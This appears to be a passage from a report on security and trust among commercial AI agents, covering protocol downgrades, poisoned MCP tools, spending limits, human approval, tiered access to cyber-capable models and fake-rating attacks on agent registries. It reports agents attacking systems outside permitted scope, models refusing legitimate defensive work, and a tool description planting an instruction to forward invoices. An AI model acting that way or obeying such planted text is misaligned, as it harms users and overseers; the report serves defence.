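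Similar downgrades are possible in A2A. An Agent Card can list several ways to connect, and the specification recommends that callers try another if their first choice fails. The Agentic AI Foundation, which oversees the protocol, says that an agent must treat a request with no version number as version 0.3. Cards in that version could include signatures, but only version 1.0 specified exactly how to produce and check them. A compromised gateway could delete the version number from the purchasing agent's request, and a sales agent that supports both versions would answer in the version 0.3 format.

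Removing the signature from a card is even simpler. Because signing is optional, the card then looks like one from an honest supplier that never signed its card. A2A's Python software reports an error if the signature is missing, but a company that doesn't want to lose suppliers that don't sign may tell its agent to ignore the error.

The specification closes some of these gaps. Every connection method an agent offers must support the same kinds of authentication, and an agent may not quietly substitute an older version of an extension (an optional addition to the protocol). But if the caller asks for an extension the agent doesn't support, the agent should normally continue without it. If that extension was a security check, the purchasing agent has to notice that it is missing.

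One fix is to sign the negotiation. Each side computes a fingerprint of every option either side offered and the one they chose, and protects it with a key that the attacker doesn't have. If a gateway has deleted an option, the fingerprints will differ and the connection will fail. TLS 1.3, the current standard for encrypting web traffic, protects its negotiation this way. But this doesn't stop a dishonest sales agent from claiming to support only the weak format, because both fingerprints will then match.

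The purchasing agent therefore also needs its own minimum standard, which it could adjust to the stakes. It might accept an unsigned card when asking for a price but refuse to pay a deposit without a signed one. A strict minimum can exclude honest companies, since they do not all update at once. According to Ghumare, A2A's JavaScript software reached version 1.0 four months after the specification did. A buyer that insisted on the new version from the first day would have turned away suppliers waiting for that software.

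### Tools that anyone can publish

A registry open to any tool gives agents new abilities quickly. Stein cites an unofficial MCP server for Google Calendar, which a developer published in December 2024. Anthropic added its own calendar tool in April 2025, and OpenAI did so in August. Before then, people who wanted a calendar tool had to give a stranger's program access to their appointments.

Publishing a tool is also getting easier. Stein looked for signs that AI coding agents had helped to write MCP servers and found them in 6% of new servers in January 2025, 62% in February 2026, and 28% across the whole period. A single trace in a project's public records was enough to count, so the figures don't measure how much of the code AI wrote. Part of the rise may come from better labelling. Claude Code, which accounted for 69% of the AI-assisted servers, did not exist in January 2025, and by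 default it adds its name to the changes it makes.

A registry whose staff inspect every tool by hand will struggle if coding agents let developers produce tools much faster than before. Fraudsters can use the same agents to publish hundreds of variants of a harmful tool and wait for one to pass inspection. Using AI to write a tool doesn't in itself make the tool dangerous, and it may remove some mistakes.

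The agent has little information to help it choose among these tools. *Tool Annotations as Risk Vocabulary* (Hungerford, Morrow and Chang, 2026) explains that MCP servers can label their own tools, for instance as read-only or destructive. A malicious server can therefore label a file-deleting tool as read-only. MCP's guidance is to distrust these labels unless they come from a trusted server, so the agent still has to find out which servers to trust.

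*Breaking the Protocol* (Maloyan and Namiot, 2026) traces this to the design of MCP, which has no way to verify the permissions a server claims. The paper also found that trust spreads between servers when an agent uses several. Suppose the purchasing agent adds a free currency converter whose description tells it to send a copy of every invoice to another address. The converter cannot read invoices, but the agent can read them with its accounting tool. If each tool independently had a 1% chance of being malicious, an agent with 20 tools would have an 18% chance of having at least one malicious tool.

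A third weakness they identified involves a feature that lets servers send requests to the agent's language model. Under the July version of MCP, developers should not use this feature in new software, but it will keep working for at least a year.

Tool signing addresses part of the problem. The publisher signs a fingerprint of the tool's name, description, inputs, version and code. The registry checks that the publisher controls the web domain it lists the tool under, so a stranger cannot publish a payment tool in a bank's name. When the furniture maker approves a tool, its software saves the fingerprint and blocks the tool if the fingerprint changes. This protects against a publisher that offers a harmless converter and adds the instruction about invoices a month later.

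It does not protect against a tool that was harmful when the company approved it. Like the fingerprints in Zhou's certificates, it also cannot detect when the publisher of a closed tool changes its code. The furniture maker still needs someone to review each tool and limit what data it can reach. This is manageable for a purchasing agent with a stock list, an accounting tool and a payment tool, but much harder for a personal assistant that looks for a new tool whenever its owner asks for something new.

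## Rules of access, limits and removal

Signed cards, credentials and certificates give the purchasing agent evidence about the supplier. In line with NIST's tenets, separate software should decide what the agent may do based on that evidence, using rules the agent's language model cannot change, and only that software should be able to release money.

### From a request to an answer

To pay the 3,000-euro deposit, the purchasing agent would submit a request with the supplier's name, bank account and signed offer, the amount, and the purpose. The policy software could then work through these steps:

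1. It checks that the purchasing agent has authority to buy brackets and that this authority has not expired.
2. It verifies the supplier's signatures and credentials itself, because a hijacked agent could misreport them.
3. It compares the stated purpose with the company's records. A deposit for brackets should match an open order for brackets.
4. It assesses the risk, which depends on the amount, whether the bank account is new, and whether anyone could reverse the payment.
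5. It refuses, allows the payment with limits, allows it in full, or refers it to a person. It logs the reason.

If the business register doesn't respond at step 2, the software should hold the payment. Otherwise, an attacker could avoid the check by knocking the register offline.

The furniture maker's rules might look like this. The amounts are illustrative, and each row adds to the proof in the row above.

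| What the supplier has proved | Up to €100 | €101 to €1,000 | €1,001 to €5,000 | Above €5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Escrow only | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |
| A real company made the offer | Pay | Escrow only | Escrow, if a person agrees | Refuse |
| The bank account belongs to that company | Pay | Pay | Escrow only | Escrow, if a person agrees |
| An assessor has inspected its factory | Pay | Pay | Pay | Pay, if a person agrees |

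If the supplier has shown only that it is a real company, a manager must approve the 3,000 euros before they go into escrow. If its bank also confirms the account, the manager's approval isn't needed. The supplier could also ask for a smaller deposit, so an honest company with few documents can still start trading.

A supplier with a confirmed account could try to avoid escrow by asking for four payments of 750 euros. The software should apply the table to the total the furniture maker has paid that supplier for goods it has not yet received.

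### Limits, delays and sanctions

A spending limit caps the loss even if every other check fails. If the purchasing agent can spend at most 5,000 euros a day and the company takes two days to notice a hijacking, it can lose at most 10,000 euros. Halving the limit or the detection time halves the possible loss. Rate limits do the same for other actions, for example by capping the number of customer records an agent can read in an hour. But limits can also block legitimate activity in a busy week, so the company needs a way to raise them temporarily.

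Permissions can also expire when a task ends. If an agent's permission to pay the bracket supplier ends once the final balance is paid, the agent won't have permission to pay a forged invoice that a fraudster sends a month later.

A waiting period gives people time to notice a problem. When a supplier announces a new bank account, the software could hold payments to that account for 24 hours while someone calls the supplier, on a phone number the company already had, to confirm the change. The delay inconveniences an honest supplier that has just changed banks, but it could stop the hijacked delivery agent described earlier, even if that agent had permission to change the account.

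Sanctions can increase in steps too. If two buyers complain to a marketplace about the sales agent, the marketplace could first require escrow for all the agent's orders, then suspend it, and finally remove it. Suspension is easy to reverse, so it can require weaker evidence than removal. A competitor could exploit this with false complaints, so a suspension should probably end after a few days unless the marketplace finds something wrong.

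Whom to remove depends on where the harm started. If the supplier is a fraudster, removing only its agent achieves little, because the supplier can start another. If an attacker hijacked an honest supplier's agent, the marketplace should cancel that agent's keys and let the supplier return with a clean agent. A removed supplier may still hold deposits, so it needs enough access to deliver or refund existing orders.

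Appeals are especially important because even an accurate screening test can exclude more honest applicants than dishonest ones. A supplier needs to know why it was removed, and someone who did not make the original decision should consider its reply.

Someone must have the power to impose the sanction. A company can shut down any agent in a system it governs alone, while sanctions in a shared marketplace depend on rules its members have agreed on. The open internet has no central authority, as Reid and colleagues point out, so the furniture maker can refuse to deal with the supplier but cannot stop it from approaching the next buyer.

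### Why a person cannot approve everything

The software around an agent's model can include checkpoints where a manager approves actions, but requiring approval for every action could overwhelm the manager. Reid and colleagues list oversight that "saturates faster than humans can intervene" among the failures to expect.

Suppose the purchasing agent asks for approval 200 times a day, and one request in 2,000 is harmful. If each approval takes 20 seconds, the manager spends over an hour a day on approvals and sees a harmful request about once every ten working days. She will probably start approving by reflex, as NIST warns, long before a harmful request arrives. An attacker can worsen this approval fatigue by triggering many harmless requests before the harmful one.

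Now suppose the policy software refers only four requests a day to her, and these include 80% of the harmful ones. One in 50 of the requests she sees is then harmful, and she has time to call the supplier. The other 20% of harmful requests never reach her, so spending limits still matter.

The company can also estimate which payments deserve her time. If a review costs 10 euros and catches half of all frauds, it is worthwhile when

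0.5 × probability of fraud × amount at risk > 10 euros.

For a 3,000-euro deposit, this means a probability of fraud above about 0.7%. For a 60-euro deposit, the probability has to exceed 33%, and at that level refusing would be more sensible.

Some developers now automate part of the review. OpenAI's coding tool, Codex, has an auto-review mode that checks actions requiring extra permissions and can block destructive ones. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) encourages security teams to use this mode instead of giving agents full access. Fatigue doesn't affect automated review, but an attacker who finds a flaw in it may be able to exploit it repeatedly.

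The company must also decide what happens when nobody is available to answer. When OpenAI's monitoring pauses an agent in ChatGPT or Codex, it may ask the user to review the action. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) explains that if a company runs the agent through OpenAI's programming interface, the task stops instead. Stopping a purchase may delay production, but the approval step is pointless if the agent carries on without an answer.

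### How payment networks recognise agents

Card companies divide decisions about payments between several parties, and they began extending this system to agents in April 2025, when Mastercard launched Agent Pay and Visa announced Intelligent Commerce. Google followed in September with the Agent Payments Protocol, which also covers payments that don't use cards.

In Mastercard's scheme, an agent must be registered and verified before it can pay. It then receives a token, a substitute for the card number that works only for that agent and within the cardholder's permissions. Visa also uses tokens and lets cardholders set spending limits. Its Trusted Agent Protocol lets a shop recognise an approved agent by the signature on the agent's requests, much as Web Bot Auth does.

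Google's protocol uses signed statements called mandates. If the buyer is present, they sign the exact purchase and price. If not, they sign conditions in advance, such as "4,000 steel brackets for at most 6,000 euros". The shop and the payment provider can then compare the purchase with what the buyer authorised, but they still have to decide which agents to trust.

Several parties can refuse a payment. The network can decline to register the agent or can cancel its token, the buyer's bank can reject a suspicious transaction, and the shop can turn the agent away. Each has different information. For example, the bank knows the buyer's spending habits, while the shop knows more about the order.

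At launch, losses mostly followed the existing rules of the payment method. If a supplier takes a card payment and never delivers, the buyer can usually dispute the charge, and the supplier or its bank may have to return the money. A mandate adds evidence of what the buyer approved but doesn't determine who bears the loss. It could weaken the furniture maker's case if a hijacked agent bought something that met the conditions the buyer had signed. A deposit sent by ordinary bank transfer is usually much harder to recover, so the supplier's choice of payment method is a reason to raise or lower the limit.

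### Who may use a model that can hack

AI companies face a similar access decision when a model has dangerous skills. In September 2026, OpenAI concluded that its new flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, had reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity under the company's own safety rules. With the right tools, Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI planned to release the model widely but give only a small group of testers access to its advanced cyber capabilities.

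This group included the US government and companies that protect critical infrastructure, according to *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model’s advanced cyber features* (Forlini, 2026). OpenAI declined to name the organisations. It said it would widen access through Daybreak, its programme for cyber defenders, once it was confident in the safeguards.

Daybreak has two tiers. Blue is for work such as reviewing code, analysing malware and responding to attacks. Red also covers authorised attacks on a company's own systems to find weaknesses. By the end of November 2026, OpenAI had set these rules:

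| Access | Who can get it | Astra's safeguards | Specialised cyber models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Ordinary customers | Standard | None |
| Daybreak Blue | Approved individuals and organisations | Standard, unless the organisation also has Red | None |
| Daybreak Red | Approved businesses | Fewer refusals | GPT-5.6 Cyber |
| Red with extra approval | Businesses approved for that model | Fewer refusals | GPT-5.6 Cyber and GPT-6 Cyber |

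The expansion OpenAI promised in September has therefore been limited. An independent researcher with Blue access still gets Astra's standard safeguards. The newer GPT-6.2 Astra is stricter, because even Blue users in a Red-approved organisation must have Red switched on to get fewer refusals.

Individuals must be at least 18, have a paid plan, verify their identity and protect their account with a physical security key. OpenAI gave existing users until 1 October to meet the account requirements. Individuals cannot apply for Red. Organisations may have to describe their security expertise, the work they plan to do and the accounts they will use. Paying for a contract does not guarantee approval.

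Approved users may test only systems they own or have permission to test, and they may not resell their access or offer it to customers. The reduced safeguards are off by default, and users have to enable them for the work that needs them. This keeps an approved company's other agents from having more power than their tasks require.

OpenAI also refuses a broader range of requests from accounts it considers higher risk, and monitors their activity across a wider context. In OpenAI's tests, Astra refused 91.5% of attempts to trick it into forbidden cyber assistance, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, an attacker would have a 59% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. This calculation shows why one refusal rate is not enough, although real attempts are unlikely to be independent.

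### Evidence that the restrictions work

What users can do depends heavily on their tier. In an August test of advanced requests, such as bypassing a login or combining several exploits, GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% with standard access and 2.0% with Blue. GPT-5.6 Cyber, available through Red, completed 95.0%. OpenAI designed the test, but the gap is large enough to show that Blue offers little for this kind of work.

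OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI* reports that defenders have also used the models to fix real flaws. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, found four vulnerabilities in software used by EU institutions, all of which have fixes. Poland's national response team found six in the software of MikroTik routers and confirmed that the manufacturer's fixes stopped attacks it had observed. In a wider European review, software maintainers assessed 88 suspected flaws and confirmed 95% of them, though that figure covers other companies' models as well as OpenAI's.

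OpenAI says GPT-6 Cyber, launched on 5 November, found 81 serious, previously unreported flaws in the Firefox browser and produced working exploits for 948 flaws in Linux, the operating system that most servers run. OpenAI sent the Linux maintainers 304 critical findings with proposed fixes, according to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber To Find And Fix Security Flaws* (2026).

These results show that the models can help defenders, but they are little evidence of whether restricting access stopped any attackers. OpenAI could have found many of these flaws without giving anyone else access. To judge the restrictions, outsiders would need to know how many malicious applicants OpenAI rejected, how many it accepted, and how many honest applicants it rejected. OpenAI's account of the programme doesn't include these numbers.

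Vetting the user doesn't guarantee that the agent will behave. In OpenAI's tests without special instructions about scope, GPT-5.6 Cyber attacked services outside the permitted scope in about one in 18 tests, and GPT-6 Cyber in about one in 1,400. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July during an OpenAI evaluation, so better customer screening would not have stopped them.

### A head start that not everyone gets

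The main argument for access tiers is that they give defenders time. Attackers will eventually have similar tools, so OpenAI wants trusted defenders to find and repair flaws first. The Next Web calls this a reasonable but unfalsifiable bet, because nobody can prove that the defenders' head start ended at the right time.

How much the head start helps depends partly on how soon attackers can get an open-weight model, which anyone can download and whose safeguards anyone can remove. Suppose defenders have 400 serious flaws to repair and can fix 60 a month. An eight-month head start would be long enough to fix them all, but a five-month one would leave 100 unfixed. Users also have to install the fixes, and attackers can study a published fix to learn about the flaw it repairs.

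The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found that open-weight models lagged the best closed models on cyber tasks by 6 to 10 months in 2025. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* puts DeepSeek's V4-Pro level with Claude Opus 4.5, a closed model released five months earlier. AISI cautions that this result doesn't predict how soon open models will match the larger advances that followed. So Astra's head start could be longer, but defenders would be unwise to count on it.

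Restrictions can leave defenders worse equipped than attackers. Many defenders encounter frequent refusals from the leading models, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). Anthropic's models refused to help Hugging Face respond to the July attack, so it turned to an open Chinese model, Forlini reports. Some researchers also say Blue's limits put them at a disadvantage against attackers who use open models without guardrails, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers*.

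Small firms and independent researchers have the most reason to complain. OpenAI reviews applicants for identity, risk and "ability to strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem". The last criterion favours a maker of widely used software over an equally honest furniture manufacturer that wants to protect its own order system. It also gives OpenAI considerable power over who can compete in the security business.

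OpenAI has tried to widen access in two ways. It has committed $1 billion in subsidised use over six months for groups such as local governments, community banks, nonprofits and open-source maintainers, though its *Apply for Daybreak access credits* says that expressing interest guarantees neither funding nor access to a model. It also lets approved security companies build the models into their products under a partner programme described in OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands*. A small manufacturer that can afford such a product could then benefit without passing the vetting itself.

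Poorer countries may find both routes harder. The government users that OpenAI names are mostly in European or NATO countries, and some individual applicants elsewhere have complained that the identity check rejected them because of their country. People in poorer countries still benefit when someone fixes Firefox or Linux, because the update is free to everyone. They get much less protection for a local bank's own software, because no foreign defender has a reason to inspect it.

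## Reputation built on past conduct

Under its payment rules, the furniture maker asks suppliers for documents. A small supplier may have few of them but may still have treated its last 200 customers well. With a reliable record of those sales, the purchasing agent could reasonably pay a deposit that the documents alone would not justify. A reputation system is meant to provide such a record. It can work even if nobody knows the supplier's legal name, provided that it is hard to replace names or fake ratings.

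### Why a record keeps strangers honest

The prospect of future trade can keep a supplier honest, but the furniture maker may never need brackets again. A shared record lets later buyers punish the supplier on the furniture maker's behalf. Economists call this indirect reciprocity, which means helping those who have helped others.

Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Talk, Judge, Cooperate*, analyse it with a simple game. Each round pairs agents that will never meet again. One of them, the donor, can pay a cost c to give the other a larger benefit b. In the next round each agent has a new partner and the opposite role. Suppose donors help only those who have never refused to help. An agent that refuses today saves c, but the next donor will see the refusal and withhold b. If γ is what one unit in the next round is worth today, helping pays when

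γb ≥ c.

If helping lowers the helper's payoff by 1 and raises the recipient's by 5, an agent needs to value the next round only a fifth as much as the present one for helping to be worthwhile.

This incentive depends on a public record, since otherwise nobody else learns of the refusal. It also disappears if everyone knows which round is the last. Nobody has a reason to help in that round, so good conduct in the round before earns no reward either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Even with a public record and no known last round, cooperation isn't guaranteed, because nobody gains from a good record if donors ignore it.

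Private notes are a poor substitute for a shared record. If the furniture maker refuses to deal with a supplier that cheated someone else, a company that never heard about the cheating may conclude that the furniture maker is the unreliable one. *The Reciprocity Gradient* (2026) cites a 2018 analysis in which well-known rules for judging reputations could become unstable once observers had different information.

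### What a new name costs

A supplier with a bad record can abandon it and register again, so it effectively decides when its past conduct stops counting against it. Friedman and Resnick examined this problem in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (2001).

Suppose a cheat gains G once and then starts afresh. As a newcomer, it earns d less than an established member on each of its first T trades. Each trade counts for δ times as much as the one before. Cheating does not pay if

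d(1 + δ + δ² + … + δᵀ⁻¹) > G.

Suppliers might gain $200 each time they cheat. If a new name is free and buyers treat newcomers like everyone else, d is zero and a supplier can profit from cheating again and again. If newcomers instead earn $50 less on each of their first five trades, perhaps because buyers insist on a discount, a supplier that cheats and starts again under a new name loses $250 to gain $200. Ignoring the delay, it does better by staying honest.

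The loss from cheating is only slightly larger than the gain. If each trade counts for 10% less than the one before, the loss is worth about $205 today. At 15%, it is worth about $185, and cheating again becomes profitable. The calculation also assumes that every victim reports the fraud, and if only 80% do, the cheater breaks even.

The bigger drawback is that every honest newcomer also loses $250. Buyers get some of that money through lower prices, but some honest suppliers won't join. A forfeitable deposit is much cheaper for them because they normally get it back. With the earlier illustrative figures, in which the marketplace catches 40% of cheats, a deposit of about $480 would deter this fraud and cost an honest member about $14. At the same detection rate, a newcomer's losses would have to exceed $500 to deter it. Binding the agent to a real company also avoids these losses, since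 the company cannot rejoin as a newcomer.

When new names are easy to create, one party can also pose as many at once. Douceur's *The Sybil Attack* (2002) named this problem. The supplier can invent 50 satisfied customers as well as escape its angry ones. Poor terms for newcomers don't prevent this, because an invented customer doesn't need to make a profit.

### A public registry where names and ratings are cheap

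ERC-8004 is a standard for public registries of agents on blockchains. An owner registers an agent and receives a numbered identity, which can point to a file that describes the agent and its services. Anyone with a wallet (a blockchain account) can then rate the agent, except its owner and authorised operators. The standard also provides for a registry of independent checks on agents' work, but at the time of the first large study, nobody had launched it on the chains studied.

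That study, *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026), collected every registration and rating on three blockchains from the launch, in late January and early February 2026, to 13 May.

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with a valid file that lists a service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Ratings | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
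| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Ratings without evidence of an interaction | 98.7% | 100% | 99.3% |
| Reviewers flagged as coordinated | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents left with no ratings once flagged ones are removed | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
| Median cost of moving a score across the trust threshold | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

Most of these 173,473 identities are placeholders. On Ethereum, 53% do not point to any file. The same description, of a trading agent "with on-chain reputation", appears on 49,187 agents, almost all on BNB Smart Chain. The paper's summary describes the listed services as live, but the researchers counted the services listed in the files, so the number of working agents may be lower still. A placeholder isn't necessarily a sign of bad intent. For example, the platform Nookplot received 6,975 identities on Base and passed nearly all of them on to different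 addresses.

Reviewers can attach a file that identifies a payment or a task, but almost none did. A missing file doesn't prove that the reviewer never used the agent, so the researchers also looked at payment histories on Base. Only 6.2% of reviewers there had ever sent the kind of digital-dollar transfer that agents use to pay each other. Some of the others may have tried a free service, but a buyer can't tell which ones did.

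For the last row, Xiong and colleagues set the trust threshold at an average of 90 out of 100. The median agent could reach it with one extra rating of 100, so the attack cost only the transaction fee. On Base, the median agent that had received payments had taken in $0.70, or 259 times the cost of the attack. This comparison leaves out agents to which the researchers could attribute no payments. It also counts all of an agent's payments, though a fraudster could take only part of them. But the gap is so large that neither point changes the conclusion. The study doesn't establish whether anyone has lost money because of a manipulated score.

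### How the researchers linked the reviewers

A new wallet needs money for the transaction fee before it can post a rating. Xiong and colleagues traced the first payment into each reviewer's wallet and grouped reviewers whose money led back to the same source. If wallet A funded wallet B, and B funded C, then B and C both belong to A's group. The researchers applied the same rule across the three blockchains.

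Some of these groups behaved very differently from independent customers. On BNB Smart Chain, one source had funded 20 reviewers who wrote 21,863 ratings, about three-quarters of all ratings on that chain. On Base, 80 wallets each gave a score of 100 to ten agents, and 79 of those wallets never made another transaction.

Shared funding is weaker evidence when there is no such pattern. A cryptocurrency exchange may be the first to send money to the accounts of thousands of customers who have never met. Xiong and colleagues excluded funders that were automated contracts but do not describe excluding exchanges. A platform that gives each new user a small starting balance would also look like a Sybil attacker.

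These cases are hard to tell apart even with the payment records on Base. Of the 770 ratings there that claimed a payment, 92.6% came from flagged reviewers, the same share as among ratings with no evidence. Yet 669 ratings carried a code that the researchers traced to a real transfer, nearly always into one platform's escrow account. The reviewers may have copied the details of other people's payments, or a seller may have paid itself. The reviewers may also have been real customers whose platform had funded their wallets.

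The method also misses attackers who fund each wallet from a different source. The 80 wallets on Base were funded through a contract, which the main rule doesn't count, so the researchers found them only by a separate check. The 90.6% for Base is therefore better read as the share of reviewers whose independence is in doubt than as the share who are fake.

Flagged ratings can lower scores as well as raise them. Among agents that still had at least one rating after the flagged ones were removed, the median score had been 11 points too high on Ethereum and 9 points too low on BNB Smart Chain.

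### What a score has to withstand

According to Xiong and colleagues, a buyer can rely on a score only under four conditions:

- The ratings measure the same thing on the same scale.
- A few hostile ratings cannot move the score very far.
- Each rating reflects a real interaction.
- Manipulating the score costs more than the manipulator can gain.

They found that ERC-8004's average met none of them. The standard's designers warn in the specification that an unfiltered average is open to Sybil attacks, and they expect other services to filter the reviewers. Xiong and colleagues answer that the reviewer-reputation systems needed for this do not exist yet.

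The scale problem arises because reviewers can enter almost any number and label it as they like. On Ethereum, 19 ratings are labeled "review". Their median is 4, but some are as high as 100, so some reviewers apparently scored out of 5 and others out of 100. A supplier with a 4 could therefore be excellent or terrible. Other users record revenue in dollars in the same field.

One extreme rating can also distort an average. Suppose five honest customers give the bracket supplier 80, 85, 90, 90 and 95, for an average of 88. ERC-8004 allows ratings far below zero, so a competitor could bring that average to zero with a single rating of −440. A long record offers little protection. The most-rated agent in the study had 1,552 ratings with an average of 99.9, and one rating of about −155,000 would bring that average to about zero.

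Limiting ratings to between 0 and 100 prevents this, but the competitor can still post several zeros. The median, or middle rating, holds up better at first:

| Fake zeros added to the five honest ratings | Average | Median |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88 | 90 |
| 1 | 73 | 87.5 |
| 3 | 55 | 82.5 |
| 5 | 44 | 40 |
| 6 | 40 | 0 |

The median becomes unreliable once there are as many fake ratings as honest ones. The average rated agent on Base has only 4.3 ratings, so five fake ones would be enough, and they would cost less than two cents in total.

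A supplier can push its score up in the same way. If n ratings average m, raising the average to a target τ takes

n(τ − m) / (100 − τ)

ratings of 100, rounded up. With ten ratings that average 85, the supplier needs five more to reach 90. In the study, between 68% and 88% of agents, depending on the chain, needed five or fewer.

### Repairs and what they cost

Xiong and colleagues propose several repairs but have not built or tested them. The simplest is to give each label a fixed unit and range and to compare ratings only within a label. This makes honest ratings interpretable but doesn't stop dishonest ones.

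**Ratings tied to payments.** The registry could accept ratings only from customers whose payments to the agent it has verified. This would make fake ratings more expensive, but a supplier could still pay itself through a second wallet and lose only the transaction fee. If the payment system charges 2%, a fake purchase of 1,000 euros costs 20 euros, which is little for someone who hopes to collect a 3,000-euro deposit. The rule would also prevent a buyer from leaving a rating if their agent spotted the fraud and refused to pay.

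Another fix is to cap each funder's influence, so that 80 wallets funded from one source count as one reviewer. This would stop the crudest attacks, but it has the same weakness as the method for linking reviewers. If an exchange counts as a single funder, all its honest customers share one vote, and if it doesn't, an attacker can hide among them. Capping each reviewer's influence on each agent causes fewer problems, and would limit cases like one on Base, where a single reviewer rated the same agent 1,181 times.

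Xiong and colleagues also want influencing a score to cost more when the score protects something more valuable. For example, reviewers could stake money that they would lose if someone successfully disputed their rating. Suppose five fake ratings are enough to win the furniture maker's 3,000-euro deposit. Even if every fake is caught, each stake must exceed 600 euros to make the fraud unprofitable, and few honest customers would risk that much to review some brackets.

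The purchasing agent could also limit how much it risks based on a supplier's reputation. If faking the supplier's record would cost 50 euros, that record alone should not justify a deposit above 50 euros. The limit should be lower if the supplier can show the same record to several buyers at once.

EigenTrust, an algorithm designed for file-sharing networks, gives more weight to ratings from trusted members. It usually starts with a few members that the operator trusts. They pass trust to members they have dealt with successfully, who pass it on in the same way, and the calculation repeats until the scores stop changing. Fake members who praise only each other receive no trust, however many there are.

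Suppose three established buyers, each with a weight of 0.3, rate a supplier at 20, and 100 new wallets rate it at 100. The plain average is 98. If new wallets have no weight, the weighted average is 20, but honest newcomers can't affect the score either. The operator might therefore give each new wallet a weight of 0.001. The score rises to 28, which is still low enough to warn buyers. With 10,000 new wallets it rises to 93, and at Base's prices those ratings would cost about $27. Even a tiny weight for newcomers is dangerous when new wallets are nearly free. Whoever picks the first trusted members also gains considerable power over everyone else's reputation.

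Zhang and colleagues point out that systems such as EigenTrust assume fairly stable identities, and that a single score hides differences between kinds of work. A sales agent could earn an excellent record on small orders for screws and then cheat on a large order for custom brackets. Zhang and colleagues propose a separate reputation for each topic, but this makes each record shorter, and short records are the easiest to fake.

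No scoring method helps if someone else takes control of the rated agent. Owners can transfer an ERC-8004 identity like other blockchain tokens, and its ratings go with it, so a fraudster could buy an agent along with its reputation. An attacker who hijacks an honest supplier's agent gets its reputation too. The purchasing agent should therefore disregard ratings from before a recent change of owner, and keep its spending limit even for a supplier with a perfect record.

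### Experiments with language-model agents

Laboratory experiments look much more encouraging than the public registry. *Reputation as a Solution to Cooperation Collapse in LLM-based MASs* (Ren, Fu and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 agents running on GPT-4o mini, some instructed to be public-spirited and others to be selfish. After each encounter, an agent wrote a short assessment of its partner, with a score from −1 to 1. It could share its opinion with other agents, and it decided whether to keep the partner for future rounds.

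The agents played three games. In the prisoner's dilemma, two agents earn 3 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if neither does, but an agent that betrays a cooperative partner earns 5 and leaves the partner with nothing. In the second game, agents chose whether to join an inconvenient energy-saving programme. In the third, an investor's money doubled in the hands of a trustee, who could share it as agreed or keep more. The researchers ran each game five times and measured cooperation over the last five rounds:

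| | Prisoner's dilemma | Energy saving | Investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reputation and gossip | 93% | 85% | 98% |
| Reputation without gossip | 90% | 81% | 96% |
| Gossip without reputation | 46% | 29% | 26% |
| Neither | 9% | 19% | 17% |

Gossip made little difference once agents kept their own assessments. Among 20 agents that meet repeatedly, each can judge the others mostly from personal experience, but the furniture maker has never dealt with the bracket supplier. About 90% of the gossip in the energy-saving game was also positive, so it would have given a stranger few warnings.

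Zhu and colleagues made sure that no two agents met twice, so no agent had personal experience of its partner. They ran the donation game described above five times with each of eight models from 2024 and 2025. After each round, the recipient could post a public message about the donor in one of five tones, from praise to harsh criticism. The researchers told every agent to maximise its own long-term reward.

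| Model | Cooperation without gossip | Cooperation with gossip |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1, reasoning mode | 0% | 100% |
| o4-mini | 0% | 98% |
| Kimi K2 | 0% | 73% |
| Qwen3 | 0% | 69% |
| GPT-4o mini | 36% | 99% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, chat mode | 0% | 94% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 94% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 8% | 60% |

The researchers class the first four as reasoning models, and these behaved much as the theory predicts. They usually helped when there was a public record and never helped without one. When they knew which round would be the last, they mostly refused to help, even with gossip. Some of the chat models kept cooperating even though it no longer benefited them. With gossip, cooperation varied widely between runs for Kimi K2, Qwen3 and Gemini, which suggests that the same rules can lead a group to quite different results.

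The system also withstood some attacks. When one agent always refused to help, the others helped it less and less as complaints accumulated. The researchers then added two attackers who never helped, praised each other and invented complaints about everyone else. With most models, the ordinary agents still earned more than the attackers, partly because they checked public messages against their own experience.

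Replacing the messages with a bare 1 or 0 made cooperation drop sharply unless the agents had agreed that 1 meant good. Even then, several models did worse than with full messages. ERC-8004's unlabelled scales create similar confusion. Agents that can read might do better with a short account of what happened than with a number, but these accounts would give fraudsters another place to hide a prompt injection.

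These experiments show that language models can use a reliable record, but they provide much less evidence about whether an open market can keep one reliable. Every agent had one fixed name, so none could escape its record by returning under a new name. Each message about an exchange came from an agent that had taken part in it, even if that agent lied. Two liars in a small group are also a mild test compared with a registry where most reviewers may be colluding.

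The donation game was also too short to include a cheat who first trades honestly for a year. Its agents believed it would go on indefinitely, but each made only four decisions as a donor. In some of the other games, the instructions reminded agents that public messages might affect how others treated them, which a real operator may not do. Reid and colleagues expect some failures in open environments to appear only at the scale of whole populations of agents, and 20 agents are too few to show them.

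A closer test of the theory would let agents buy a new name at a price the experimenters vary. If the models reason as strategically as Zhu and colleagues found, they should start cheating once a new name costs less than they gain by cheating.

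## Commitments, mediators and dispute settlement

A good record keeps a supplier honest only while the supplier expects to need it. A supplier that plans to close next month may still deliver if a commitment device, which sets a penalty in advance, would make it lose more than it gained by breaking its promise.

### How large the penalty has to be

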